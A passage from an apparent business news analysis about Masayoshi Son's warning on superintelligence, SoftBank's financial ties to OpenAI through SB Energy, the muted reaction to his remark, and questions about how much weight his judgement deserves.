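SoftBank might be reluctant to press hard. OpenAI is an investor and a customer in SoftBank's data-centre company, SB Energy, which SoftBank wants to take public at a valuation of perhaps $50 billion. Any condition that slowed OpenAI could also reduce its need for SB Energy's data centres.

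### Few replies

Hardly anyone seems to have responded publicly to Son's warning, and no well-known safety researcher or large SoftBank shareholder appears to have done so. The news sites that carried the remark mostly treated it as a surprise from a famous optimist.

Investors were focused on SoftBank's debts. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors, who recommends betting against the shares, told Reuters that "the bets are much bigger than we've ever seen". Safety researchers had better-informed warnings to discuss that month, from people who had worked at AI labs.

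Even if Son is entirely sincere, how much weight his fear deserves depends on how much he knows about superintelligence. He is an investor, not an AI researcher, though he talks to Altman and OpenAI's engineers and so may hear about new models early. Some people at SoftBank think he listens to Altman too much. Tangermann cites a Bloomberg report from May in which insiders described Son as star-struck and said they worried that the deal could go badly wrong. His judgement of technology companies has also been uneven. He made a fortune from the Chinese internet company Alibaba but put $16 billion into the office-rental company WeWork, which went bankrupt.
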